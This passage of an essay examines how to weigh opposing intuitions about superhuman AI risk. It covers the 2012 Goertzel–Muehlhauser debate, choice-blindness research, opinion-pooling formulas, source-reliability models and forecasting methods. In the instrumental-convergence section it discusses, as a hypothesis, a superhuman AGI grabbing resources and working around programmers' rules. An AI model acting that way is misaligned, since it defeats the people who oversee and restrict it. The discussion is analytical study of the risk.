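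Goertzel described a conversation that came close to this test. In 2010 Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute gave a guest lecture in a course he co-taught at Rutgers University. By his account, she told the students a version of the Scary Idea, that an AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. He asked why, and she answered that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly be unfriendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. She then fell back on the claim that the risk wasn't zero and that the stakes justified great care.

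Goertzel said he had much the same argument with five other people connected with the institute, and that its community kept believing the original claim. If so, the belief depended little on the point about random minds. But this is one side's recollection, and Salamon may have had other arguments she didn't bring up in class. People in a live debate also often retreat to whatever is easiest to defend without changing their minds about the rest.

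### Arguments that could have come out the other way

An argument is weaker evidence if its author was always going to find one. Suppose a line of inquiry favours the pessimists 80% of the time if superhuman AI is dangerous and 30% of the time if it isn't. A researcher tries one line of inquiry and would publish the result either way. A pessimistic result is then about 2.7 times as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise a bystander's probability of danger from 50% to 73%.

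Now suppose the researcher tries up to five independent lines of inquiry and tells people only about one that favours the pessimists. The researcher will have something to publish 99.97% of the time if the danger is real and 83% of the time if it isn't. The ratio falls to 1.2, and the bystander should move from 50% to only 55%, even if the published argument is word for word the same. (A reader who can check every step of the argument needn't make this discount.)

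In March 2012 Muehlhauser promised to write up a clear case for the Scary Idea or, if he couldn't, for whatever he believed after trying to make the arguments formal. Goertzel suspected that the institute's staff would find huge holes in the arguments if they tried this, or that they had avoided trying because they already sensed the holes. Muehlhauser's promise left room for a different conclusion, which would make a paper in favour of the Scary Idea better evidence, as long as readers would also have heard about a failure.

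### Dmytry's graph

Earlier in 2012, someone posting as Dmytry in the same online discussions had drawn what he called a "belief propagation graph" for AI risk. It showed the routes by which someone might arrive at a belief about the danger. Each route had a latency, which engineers use to mean the time a signal takes to get through a circuit.

Dmytry compared how quickly people could form beliefs about AI risk in different ways. Biases were the fastest. Rules of thumb for classifying beliefs took slightly longer, and imagining the AI as a person took longer still. A valid estimate was the slowest, since it required many complicated steps full of unknowns, and he thought it would take nearly as long as building the AI. People already had strong beliefs about the risk and nobody had built the AI, so he concluded that they must have formed those beliefs in one of the faster ways.

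The rule about timing is sound, since a cause has to come before its effect. Dai was already worried in 1997, for example, so nothing the institute published later can have started his worry. But an argument that came too late to start a belief may still support it now.

Dmytry's claim that a valid estimate would take so long is doubtful. People can often get a rough but reliable answer without the full calculation. For example, they can know that a particular lottery ticket will probably lose without simulating the draw. The institute thought it had a similar shortcut, because human wants are so complex that a machine would have to be aimed at them very precisely. That shortcut may be a bad one, but the length of the full calculation doesn't show that it is. If it did, it would also discredit Goertzel's belief that a well-raised AGI would be benevolent, which he reached without building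 one.

Dai told Dmytry that the idea had potential and looked new to him, but he objected to the choice of subject. He thought the first examples of a new method should make the method clear, and that Dmytry should establish it on simpler cases before applying it to one where people are easily biased. Otherwise Dmytry might be rationalizing too, in which case the theory would fail once someone examined it by itself. Another reader still did not understand what the model was and asked for a rigorous statement of it.

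Dmytry then offered a calmer example and conceded that it might have been the better one to start with. Someone has to predict the income from a planned software project in far less time than the programmers will need to write the software. The forecaster has no time for a detailed estimate, so they look at how similar projects have done. This is a much better test, because the forecaster can eventually compare the prediction with the project's actual income. It also counts against Dmytry's conclusion about AI, since the fast method here is an ordinary outside view, which is a respectable way to forecast.

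### A map of the 2012 dialogue

Muehlhauser and Goertzel are good subjects for tracing how intuitions produced arguments because they wrote down and dated their reasons. Muehlhauser's intuition was that a superhuman AGI would "almost certainly" pursue something other than what people want, and Goertzel's was that a very intelligent system would not stay devoted to a stupid goal.

In April 2012 they argued about Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will*, which contains a two-part thesis about instrumental convergence. The first part is that certain intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, would help an agent achieve its goal for "a wide range" of final goals and situations. The second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those aims.

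Goertzel accepted the first half but denied that the second followed from it. He thought the step assumed that agents would arise through something like natural selection, in which the ones that grabbed resources would win. Engineers who designed an AGI carefully might produce something quite different.

Some notation makes the gap easier to see. Let R be an aim such as acquiring resources, and let g stand for each final goal that an AGI might have. Then

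P(the AGI pursues R) = Σ P(g) × P(the AGI pursues R, given g)

where P(g) is the probability that the AGI people actually build has goal g. "A wide range" tells us that R is useful for many of the goals on the list, but nothing about how likely each goal is. Suppose R is useful for 900 of 1,000 possible goals, and that an AGI pursues R whenever it is useful. If engineers are equally likely to end up with any of the goals, the AGI has a 90% chance of pursuing R. If they have an 80% chance of ending up with one of the other 100, the figure is only 20%.

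Muehlhauser replied that intelligent systems will pursue such aims because they make plans to achieve their goals. Programmers might add rules against it, but a superhuman AGI would realize it could do better by finding a way around them. This is an argument that the second probability in the formula is high. Goertzel's answer the next day was mainly about the first. He complained that "a wide range" falls well short of "nearly all feasible" goals. If Bostrom had written the stronger phrase, Goertzel would have rejected the premise but been more willing to accept what followed from it. Neither man pointed out that they were largely arguing about different parts of the formula.

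Bostrom's other thesis was that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel said this might be true but asked why anyone should care what is possible in principle. He proposed instead an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that intelligence and goals are closely related in practice, so some goals are much more likely than others at a given level of intelligence. Both theses can be true, since a possible combination can still be very improbable.

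One reader thought the institute had made its case unnecessarily hard by defending Bostrom's thesis. It was enough, this reader thought, to say that nobody knew which goals go with great power, so there was no reason to expect a powerful machine to share human values. That argument puts the burden of proof on Goertzel, but it only supports uncertainty, which is weaker than "almost certainly".

Goertzel then made an unsupported inference of his own. Bostrom had written that a superintelligence that valued only calculating the digits of pi would be no harder to build than one that valued human welfare, and probably easier. Goertzel objected that Bostrom gave no evidence for this. He reasoned that because calculating pi may not need superintelligence, it may be an unlikely goal for a superintelligence. He concluded that if someone tried to build such a machine and connected it to the real world,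 its goal would "very likely" be subverted and replaced by a less idiotic one. He went from "may" to "very likely" within one sentence, and he gave no reason why a machine would lose a goal just because the goal was easy to pursue.

A reader answered that plenty of people have happily spent years on pi although nothing in their nature told them to. This would be a good reply to someone who thought a superintelligence would get bored, but another reader pointed out that Goertzel had never mentioned boredom. A third suggested that the machine's makers or the government would shut it down, and that silly goals wouldn't attract funding. If so, few such machines would exist. But the institute was worried about a machine too powerful to shut down, and it doesn't follow that such a machine would change its goal.

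Goertzel made his best argument earlier, in March. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real intelligent system may run partly on processes it doesn't reflect on, and its goals might then drift as it interacts with the world. This is a reason to expect drift, but Goertzel had only a "strong intuition" that the drift would be away from stupid goals. The argument is also awkward for his own plans, because a system that can drift away from a goal about Mickey Mouse might also drift away from the kindness its teachers had tried to instil.

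In all four of these arguments the conclusion goes beyond what the premise supports.

| Who argued it | Premise | What it supports | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute, by Goertzel's account | A random mind would almost never be friendly | A randomly chosen design would be dangerous | An AGI built without a theory of friendliness will almost surely destroy humanity |
| Muehlhauser | Some aims help with a wide range of goals | Some AGIs would have a reason to pursue them | Intelligent systems will pursue them |
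| Goertzel | Explicit goals are costly to pursue | An AGI's goals may drift | They will drift away from stupid goals |
| Goertzel | Calculating pi may not need superintelligence | People may have little reason to build a superintelligence for it | A superintelligence built for it would very likely lose that goal |

Goertzel called the Mickey Mouse goal stupid in January, before he gave the argument about computation in March and the one about pi in April. His intuition therefore probably came before his arguments, although people don't always write things down in the order they think of them. The dialogue is less informative about which came first for Muehlhauser. The institute hired him in September 2011, when its position was already well established, and he may have met the arguments before he had any intuition.

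### Do people know their own reasons?

A bystander who can't find dated writings has to ask people why they believe what they do, and those people may not know. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained the choice. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to show them the face they had rejected. People pointed out the switch in only 13% of these trials, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). In most of the other switched trials, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

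Johansson and Hall's group called this choice blindness. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the reasons people gave for real choices and for switched ones didn't differ significantly in how certain, specific, emotional or complex they were.

Other experiments found similarly low rates at first. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 32 people in Singapore did the task on a computer and immediately reported 16.9% of the switches. But when the researchers asked afterwards whether there had been any problems, the share of participants who had reported at least one switch rose to 75%. The adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reported about 10% immediately and more than half in retrospect.

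Grassi and colleagues suspected that many people notice a switch but don't mention it. They had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer, and switched eight of each person's choices. Participants mentioned 56% of the switches. After the researchers explained the trick, participants looked at a sheet of all the pairs and picked out 84% of the switched ones. They rarely picked a pair that hadn't been switched.

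People could have worked out some of these answers afterwards by comparing what they remembered choosing with what they remembered seeing. But 30 of the 41 brought up the switches before the researchers explained anything. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened more for switches they hadn't reported than for ordinary trials. For switches that people neither reported nor later remembered, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, but there were only 16 usable trials of this kind.

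This is good evidence that people are less blind to their choices than the 13% figure suggests. It is less reassuring about their explanations, since people can evidently produce plausible reasons on request, even for a choice they know they didn't make. Ten participants never mentioned a switch during the task, mostly because they thought it was part of the experiment. Eight of them said afterwards that they had given reasons for choosing the picture they had rejected.

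A bystander shouldn't take fluency as a sign that an explanation gives the real reason. It may be worth asking people directly whether an argument convinced them or whether they found it later, since Grassi's participants described their own behaviour quite accurately when asked. On average, they estimated that they had spoken up about 4.2 of the eight switches, and the true average was 4.5. But they were recalling the past few minutes, while someone who has argued about AI for ten years may have repeated an argument so often that they no longer remember believing the conclusion without it.

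### Translators

Even people who know their reasons may overestimate how well they get them across, as the tappers did in Newton's study. When Goertzel wrote that a goal was out of harmony with the Cosmos, Muehlhauser said he didn't know what that meant. Goertzel answered that this was unfortunate for him, and that explaining it would take them too far afield. Muehlhauser's term "optimizing" seems to have been similarly unclear to Goertzel.

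The commenter who complained that readers had misunderstood Goertzel also suggested bringing in a third party who understands one side's intuitions and can explain them in language everyone follows. The commenter thought such a translator could have made at least some of Goertzel's intuitions clearer to Muehlhauser. Another commenter liked the idea, but only if the translators were very skilled.

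In *Trying to translate when people talk past each other*, Sotala (2024) describes doing this for two people who disagreed about a game. One was thinking about how their moves affected the state of the game. The other wanted to know whether people could be trusted not to change earlier agreements on their own. Each view made sense by itself, and Sotala had to grasp both to see what was going wrong. He finds this easier with a written conversation. He rereads it, looks for an interpretation that makes more sense of a particular message, and tries that interpretation on the rest.

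One reader of the 2012 dialogue suggested that people around the institute thought of every AGI as a computer program, while people like Goertzel thought of at least some AGIs as partly like persons. Several of Goertzel's stranger messages make sense together if an AGI is like a person. People's goals change as they grow up, their upbringing affects how they turn out, and an adult who cared only about the digits of pi would seem unwell. Muehlhauser's messages make sense together just as well if an AGI is a program, because a program doesn't revise its objective on the grounds that it is silly.

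A commenter in *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?* noticed another possible misunderstanding of this kind, in which one side talks about AI in general and the other about AI as people are likely to build it. The commenter advised switching to whichever topic the other person wants to discuss. Muehlhauser could have done this by dropping Bostrom's "in principle" and saying what he expected a system like OpenCog to do.

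Another participant objected that the problem may have been bad ideas rather than poor communication. A translator can't rule that out, and may even hide the problem by turning a confused view into a clear one that nobody held. The person who holds the original view should therefore confirm the translation before anyone relies on it.

### Maps that leave out the people

A bystander can also map how the claims depend on one another and ignore who came to believe what, and when. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) reports a large attempt to map the claims about catastrophic risks from advanced AI this way. It extends a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main cruxes, the questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger dispute. The team reviewed the literature, talked to experts and began building a software version that can take probability estimates.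 In an introductory series, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the team hoped the software would help people explore the subject, plan and make decisions.

This kind of map can show where a disagreement is concentrated. Suppose disaster requires that an AGI plans towards fixed goals, that those goals make resources useful to it, and that its developers fail to restrain it. A pessimist gives each condition a 95% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, for a total of about 86%. An optimist gives them 30%, 50% and 40%, for a total of 6%. If the optimist adopted only the pessimist's first figure, the total would rise to 19%. Adopting only the second would raise it to 11%, and only the third to 14%. The two should probably start by discussing whether an AGI would plan towards fixed goals.

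Drawing this map doesn't require speculating about motives, which makes it easier for both sides to accept. But its numbers may still come from the intuition it was supposed to replace. A pessimist who already feels that disaster is about 90% likely can, perhaps without noticing, choose figures for the steps that multiply to roughly that. The software would then return the original hunch and make it look more rigorous. Asking for each figure separately, before anyone sees the total, would help a little. So would asking people whether, if they had to lower one figure, they would accept a lower total or raise another figure to compensate.

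### Who draws the map

Someone who includes motives in such a map can easily be unfair. When Dai asked Dmytry for a similar graph of Goertzel's beliefs, Dmytry said it would probably have more routes from the design Goertzel had in mind and from computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing problems require. He then accused the institute of reinventing religion. Dai replied that most of this was a rant and didn't compare the sources of the two sides' beliefs.

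In Dmytry's graph for the people who feared AI, the quick routes were biases, while in the graph for Goertzel, the extra routes were technical knowledge. A critic could just as easily have started Goertzel's graph with the years and money he had put into building AGI.

One safeguard is to let each side approve its own map before anyone compares the two. This should work well for the wording of the intuition and the list of arguments, since each side is the best judge of what it meant. It works less well for the arrows, because few people will agree that they thought of their main argument after making up their minds, and some will misremember. Where the two sides dispute an arrow, they can look for dated writings, and if there are none, the map should show both versions.

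People do have some incentive to be candid. Goertzel admitted that his arguments were weaker than his intuitions, and Dai said this admission made him take Goertzel more seriously. Goertzel's closing message roughly mapped how intuitions had led to arguments on both sides. He could vouch for his own side, but Muehlhauser had already given him the last word, so nobody from the institute said in the dialogue whether he had described their side correctly.

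## Combining rival intuitions into one probability

A bystander who has weighed the people, the intuitions and the arguments still has two opposed views and needs one answer to act on. Dai's "probabilistic mixture" would give one, but he didn't say how to calculate it. Track records and reference classes can suggest how much weight each view should get, but the rule for applying the weights can change the answer as much as the weights themselves.

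### Two ways to average

The simpler rule is linear pooling, a weighted average of the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two people's probabilities, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. Logarithmic pooling takes a weighted average of the log odds instead:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% means odds of 0.25. With equal weights, the second rule amounts to multiplying the two people's odds and taking the square root.

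Suppose a pessimist gives a 20% chance that superhuman AI will cause a catastrophe, an optimist gives 0.1%, and a bystander trusts them equally. Linear pooling averages the two probabilities, which gives about 10%. Logarithmic pooling multiplies their odds, 0.25 and about 0.001, and takes the square root, which gives odds of about 0.016, or a probability of about 1.6%.

| Pessimist | Optimist | Linear pooling | Logarithmic pooling |
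|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 0.001% | 10% | 0.16% |
| 20% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Changing the optimist's estimate from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand barely affects the answer under linear pooling, but cuts it to a tenth under logarithmic pooling. An optimist who says 0% forces the logarithmic answer to 0%. When the two estimates are 20% and 0.1%, the bystander would have to put about 85% of the weight on the pessimist to get 10% from the logarithmic rule, but only 7% to get 1.6% from the linear rule.

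Linear pooling suits a bystander who thinks that one of the two people has the risk right but doesn't know which. If one plane crashes on 20% of its flights and another on 0.1%, a traveller who boards one of them at random has a 10% chance of crashing. Logarithmic pooling suits a case like that of two engineers who inspect the same plane and estimate its crash risk at 20% and 0.1%. If each engineer's odds tend to be off by some multiple, and are too high as often as too low, a sensible guess is 1.6%, because its odds are the same multiple above the lower estimate as below the higher one. Muehlhauser and Goertzel had rival ideas of what a superhuman mind would be like, so their dispute looks more like the two planes. The engineers are a better comparison for two people who share a theory and differ only in their estimates.

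The choice of averaging method also matters for published estimates. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. He argued that ordinary averages mislead when estimates span several orders of magnitude, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. In the discussion of the piece, he defended averaging in log odds as the default but accepted there was a reasonable case for simple averages.

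That case is strong when someone has to decide. Suppose there are ten equally likely possibilities, one with a 50% risk of catastrophe and nine with a 0.1% risk. One of the nine safer possibilities is probably true, but the overall chance of catastrophe is still 5.1%, and an insurer would need that figure to set a price. Logarithmic pooling of the same ten numbers gives 0.2%.

According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), logarithmic pooling has typically done better than linear pooling on past forecasts, while linear pooling has often beaten more elaborate methods that fit their data too closely. But researchers can compare these methods only on questions whose answers they know.

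The best pooling rule also depends on how the bystander wants to measure mistakes. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes a proof by Neyman and Roughgarden that every proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards honest forecasts, has a matching pooling rule. The matching rule gives the forecast with the largest guaranteed advantage over picking one person at random and repeating their number. Linear pooling matches the Brier score. In the example, a bystander who says 10% can expect a Brier score about 0.01 better than one who tosses a coin between 20% and 0.1%, whether or not the catastrophe happens. Logarithmic pooling matches the logarithmic score, which penalizes people much more harshly for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens.

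### Neither rule is fully consistent

Suppose both people see new evidence that they agree is ten times as likely if AI is dangerous than if it is not. The pessimist moves from 20% to 71% and the optimist from 0.1% to 1%, so the linear pool of their new views is 36%. But a bystander who pooled their old views first, getting 10%, and then updated on the evidence would reach 53%. Logarithmic pooling gives 14% in either order.

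A bystander can fix linear pooling here by changing the weights when the evidence arrives. The pessimist gave that evidence a higher probability than the optimist did, so the pessimist now deserves more trust. Bayes' rule raises the pessimist's weight from 50% to 74%, and the bystander then gets 53% whether they pool the two probabilities before or after updating on the evidence.

Logarithmic pooling can give a different probability of catastrophe when catastrophe is split into separate outcomes. Suppose the pessimist's 20% consists of 19% for an AI that seizes power and 1% for people misusing AI, while the optimist's 0.1% consists of 0.01% for takeover and 0.09% for misuse. If the bystander pools takeover, misuse and no catastrophe as three outcomes, then adds the results for takeover and misuse, the chance of catastrophe is 0.8%. Pooling catastrophe as a single outcome gives 1.6%, even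 though both people's beliefs are the same in each case. Linear pooling gives 10% either way.

No formula can pass both of these tests unless it adopts one person's view, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains. The statistician Dennis Lindley and others argued that the tests are unfair, because a pooled probability isn't any individual's belief and needn't behave like one. This is a good defence for a committee publishing a summary of its members' views, but it is less help to Dai's bystander, who wants to believe the result and keep learning from new evidence.

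### Treating an intuition as testimony

A bystander can also treat the two intuitions as evidence and update their own view. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) calls this bystander a "supra Bayesian". This is difficult because the bystander needs to know how likely each person would be to have their intuition if it were true and if it were false.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann have a simple model for this. They studied unreliable scientific instruments in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), and later applied their approach to human witnesses. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) sets out the model's assumptions: a reliable source says "yes" if the claim is true and "no" if false, and an unreliable source answers at random.

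Let h be the probability that the bystander gives the claim beforehand, r the chance that the source is reliable, and a the chance that an unreliable source says "yes" anyway. If the claim is true, the bystander will hear "yes" from a reliable source, or from an unreliable one by luck, with a total probability of r + (1 − r)a. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source can say "yes", with probability (1 − r)a. Bayes' rule then gives

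P(claim is true, given "yes") = h[r + (1 − r)a] / [hr + (1 − r)a]

Suppose the bystander starts at 10% and a is 50%. A "yes" then raises the probability to 14% if r is 20%, and to 50% if r is 80%.

The effect of a "yes" also depends on a. If a is 90%, because the source would call almost any new technology dangerous, a "yes" with an r of 80% raises the probability to only 38%. If a is 10%, because the source hardly ever raises an alarm without good reason, the same "yes" raises it to 82%.

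This method can give a very different answer from averaging. Suppose one person says "yes" and another says "no", the bystander trusts them equally, and a is 50%. The two reports cancel, and the bystander returns to their starting view of 10%. If the same two people had expressed their views as 90% and 10%, both pooling rules would have given 50%, because neither includes the bystander's starting view. Leaving it out is a mistake if it rests on evidence that the two people lack, but including it counts that evidence twice if they have already taken it into account.

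In the model, a reliable source never contradicts itself, so anyone who says "yes" one year and "no" the next counts as a randomizer, even a thoughtful person who changed their mind. The model also requires a yes or no answer, and it isn't clear which one a probability of 20% should count as.

### Ten people who agree

The number of people who hold an intuition can mislead a bystander badly if they got it from one another.

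Suppose the bystander again starts at 10%, and ten people each say "yes" to the claim, though each has only a 20% chance of being reliable. One such "yes" multiplies the claim's odds by 1.5. If the ten answers are independent, they multiply the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, and raise the probability from 10% to 87%. But if nine of the ten people are repeating what the first one taught them, their answers add no evidence, and the probability should be 14%.

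Most real groups fall somewhere in between. If n people make equally good numerical estimates and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, ten people are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand people are still worth slightly less than two.

Goertzel noticed that the core members of the Singularity Institute shared strong intuitions. A commenter under *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?* thought that most people who stayed in the surrounding online community acquired theirs by learning to think more like Yudkowsky. If that is right, a bystander should count the community as a few independent sources at most. Its members' agreement may still add some evidence if they checked his reasoning and would have left had they found it bad. The same discount applies to engineers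 who absorbed their optimism from shared teachers or employers.

### Trusting people who agree with you

So far the bystander has chosen r before hearing what the source says. People often judge a source by whether its claim sounds plausible instead. Merdes and colleagues give the example of Anna, who doubts that vaccines cause autism and reads a distant acquaintance's post claiming that they do. It seems reasonable for her to trust the acquaintance less afterwards, and experiments the researchers cite suggest that ordinary people reason in roughly this way.

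In Bovens and Hartmann's model, trust after a "yes" becomes

P(source is reliable, given "yes") = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

The listener's trust in the source goes up only if h is greater than a. When a is 50%, the listener must already have thought the claim more likely than not. With the same a, a listener who gives the claim a 10% chance and trusts the source at 80% will trust it at only 44% after it says "yes".

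In a long dispute, this can push people's beliefs further apart. Suppose one listener thinks it 60% likely that superhuman AI would be hostile, and another thinks it 40% likely. Both listen to a pessimist, who always says "yes", and an optimist, who always says "no". They start with 50% trust in each speaker, and a is 50%. In each round they update their belief using their current trust, and update their trust using the belief they held before that round. After five rounds, the first listener thinks hostility is 98% likely and the second thinks it is 2% likely. The first now trusts the pessimist at 84% and the optimist at 4%, and the second has the reverse.

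Neither of them has learned anything that could justify this. If they had kept a record of every report and evaluated all the reports together, starting from their original trust, they would still be at 60% and 40%. They went wrong by using their belief to adjust their trust and then using the adjusted trust to strengthen the same belief. Merdes and colleagues call the joint calculation normatively correct, but they doubt that real people could remember every report and start again each time. They also point out that the listener's changing trust no longer affects the conclusion in the joint calculation.

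Another model, by the philosopher Erik Olsson, can give worse results because it allows for sources that are systematically wrong. A listener who suspects this will treat a "yes" as evidence for "no". Suppose two listeners think a source is equally likely to have any level of reliability from 0% to 100%. They hear it say "yes" twice and update after each answer. The listener who started at 90% moves up to 94%, and the one who started at 10% moves down to 6%. Olsson, and separately Hahn and colleagues, have used such agents to simulate how groups polarize.

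A bystander can avoid the trap by estimating reliability from outcomes. Merdes and colleagues give the example of pregnancy tests, whose accuracy people can learn by waiting to see who is pregnant. For superhuman AI, this means using each person's record on other questions, despite its limits, and preferably estimating r before learning which side the person is on.

### Scoring people without knowing the answer

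Some researchers have looked for ways to get good judgements from a group even when nobody can check them. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, because they know it is a large, historic city. Those who say no probably know the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be in the minority. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The average predicted share of "yes" votes is therefore higher than the actual share, and "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

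The method also helps when voters share information. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals to guess the prices of twentieth-century artworks. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that fact once for every voter. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing the price above $30,000, but the majority vote did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method corrected this by lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

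Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art, the method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. It did best on the capitals, with 48% fewer errors, but made only 14% fewer on general knowledge. On the 290 questions for which people also stated their confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

The procedure doesn't require a known answer, and Prelec and colleagues suggest using it for legal disputes and for questions about what a policy would have done. But they say the result can't be better than the evidence people have. At best, the method would find the answer that best fits current evidence about superhuman AI, and that answer could still be wrong. It also chooses between answers rather than producing a probability, so a bystander still wouldn't know whether to believe 10% or 1.6%.

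Its theory also assumes that people know roughly how the votes would split in each possible world. Someone who knows about Harrisburg can guess how many others don't, but nobody knows what share of people would fear superhuman AI if it were safe. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others would be. This kind of error raises the predicted vote for "dangerous", which makes "safe" more likely to come out as surprisingly popular whether or not AI is safe.

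Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose splitting skilled forecasters into groups and paying each person for how close they come to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to work hard and get near the truth, each person's best strategy is to do the same.

They tested a version of reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions in early June 2021 about things like oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases at the end of the month. They told one group that its answers would be scored against what happened, and a second that its answers would be scored against the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group knew that its prizes depended on a random draw. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the first group,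 −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. The first two groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

The method can also reward everyone for agreeing on a careless answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters predicting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. If all three say zero, none can gain by saying anything else. To rule this out, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one forecaster is known to work hard, and that everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer. The second assumption is hard to accept for superhuman AI, because the tournament's participants spent months on the subject without converging.

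Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using knowledge that others lack. Karger and colleagues' remedy is to use large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding some fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them will miss it. This works for something anyone could find, such as an article in an obscure language, but not for a judgement like the carpenter's feel for wood. If someone's good intuition comes from experience they can't pass on, reciprocal scoring rewards them for leaving it out.

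### Why success elsewhere may not carry over

The experiments show that these methods work on questions where at least some people have good evidence. Some respondents knew the capital of Pennsylvania, and forecasters could look up the recent price of oil. Nobody has comparable evidence about what a superhuman machine would do, and a method for finding knowledge within a group can't produce knowledge that nobody in the group has.

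Another problem is that a forecaster could exaggerate every remote danger and still have an excellent record. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) illustrates this with two imaginary forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster was ahead on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

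These figures are so large mainly because very few of the questions concern rare events. If every question were about something with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough on the logarithmic score, which is still a lot.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that reciprocal scoring would be very valuable even if it improved accuracy only slightly, and only over the next one to five years. This is a good reason to try it, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate for 2100 trustworthy.

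### Should such numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by citing similar past cases, a well-supported theory, or a good record of judgement. Astronomers can do the first two for asteroid strikes, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics of large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of the probability of human extinction by AI "feelings dressed up as numbers", because they think that all three kinds of justification fail there.

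The estimates vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' figures for extinction by AI ran from 0.25% to 12%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph. Deaths caused by AI so far don't help narrow the range because, as titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, there are too few of them to form a trend, and any trend would describe present AI rather than the future systems that people worry about.

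Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that averaging many opinions would help, partly because they suspect self-selection has inflated most of them. They say policymakers should ignore surveys that only report researchers' combined estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports one such survey, concedes that the researchers have no unusual skill at forecasting. But it says "educated guesses are what we must all rely on" and that the researchers' guesses should be one source of evidence among several.

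Part of the objection is about political legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, and that officials must be able to explain the numbers behind a restriction. Private individuals have no such duty when choosing a career or a charity, so they can act on a hunch they couldn't defend in public. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may be useful for private decisions.

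Someone who defends using a single probability can reply that governments have to decide anyway. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and some measure would halve its probability. The measure is worth adopting if it costs less than 500 times the probability, so at a cost of 20 units, the probability has to be above 4%. Officials who compare costs and benefits and reject the measure are acting as if the probability were lower than that, even if they never write down a number.

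This reply is right about officials who reason in that way, but it doesn't answer the point about legitimacy. A government may refuse to restrict people without publicly defensible grounds because it follows a rule about who has to prove what, just as a court does when it acquits someone who is probably guilty. But the rule does harm if the danger is real, and judging whether that harm is acceptable takes at least a rough idea of the danger.

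Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. A commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* asked whether the policies shouldn't also work well if the risk is high. The commenter added that Narayanan and Kapoor are too uncertain about the risk to be confident in their claim that restricting AI would increase it. This criticism is fair because their test does more to protect people from needless restrictions than from a real catastrophe.

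Another commenter pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the probability of doom. They can't learn this from a single estimate, which already includes a guess about how much people will do to prevent doom. If the pessimist says 20% assuming little effort and the optimist says 0.1% assuming a great deal, the two may hardly disagree, and pooling their numbers would be a mistake. Forecasters in Karger and colleagues' second study gave more useful figures by estimating deaths from COVID-19 with and without each policy on a list.

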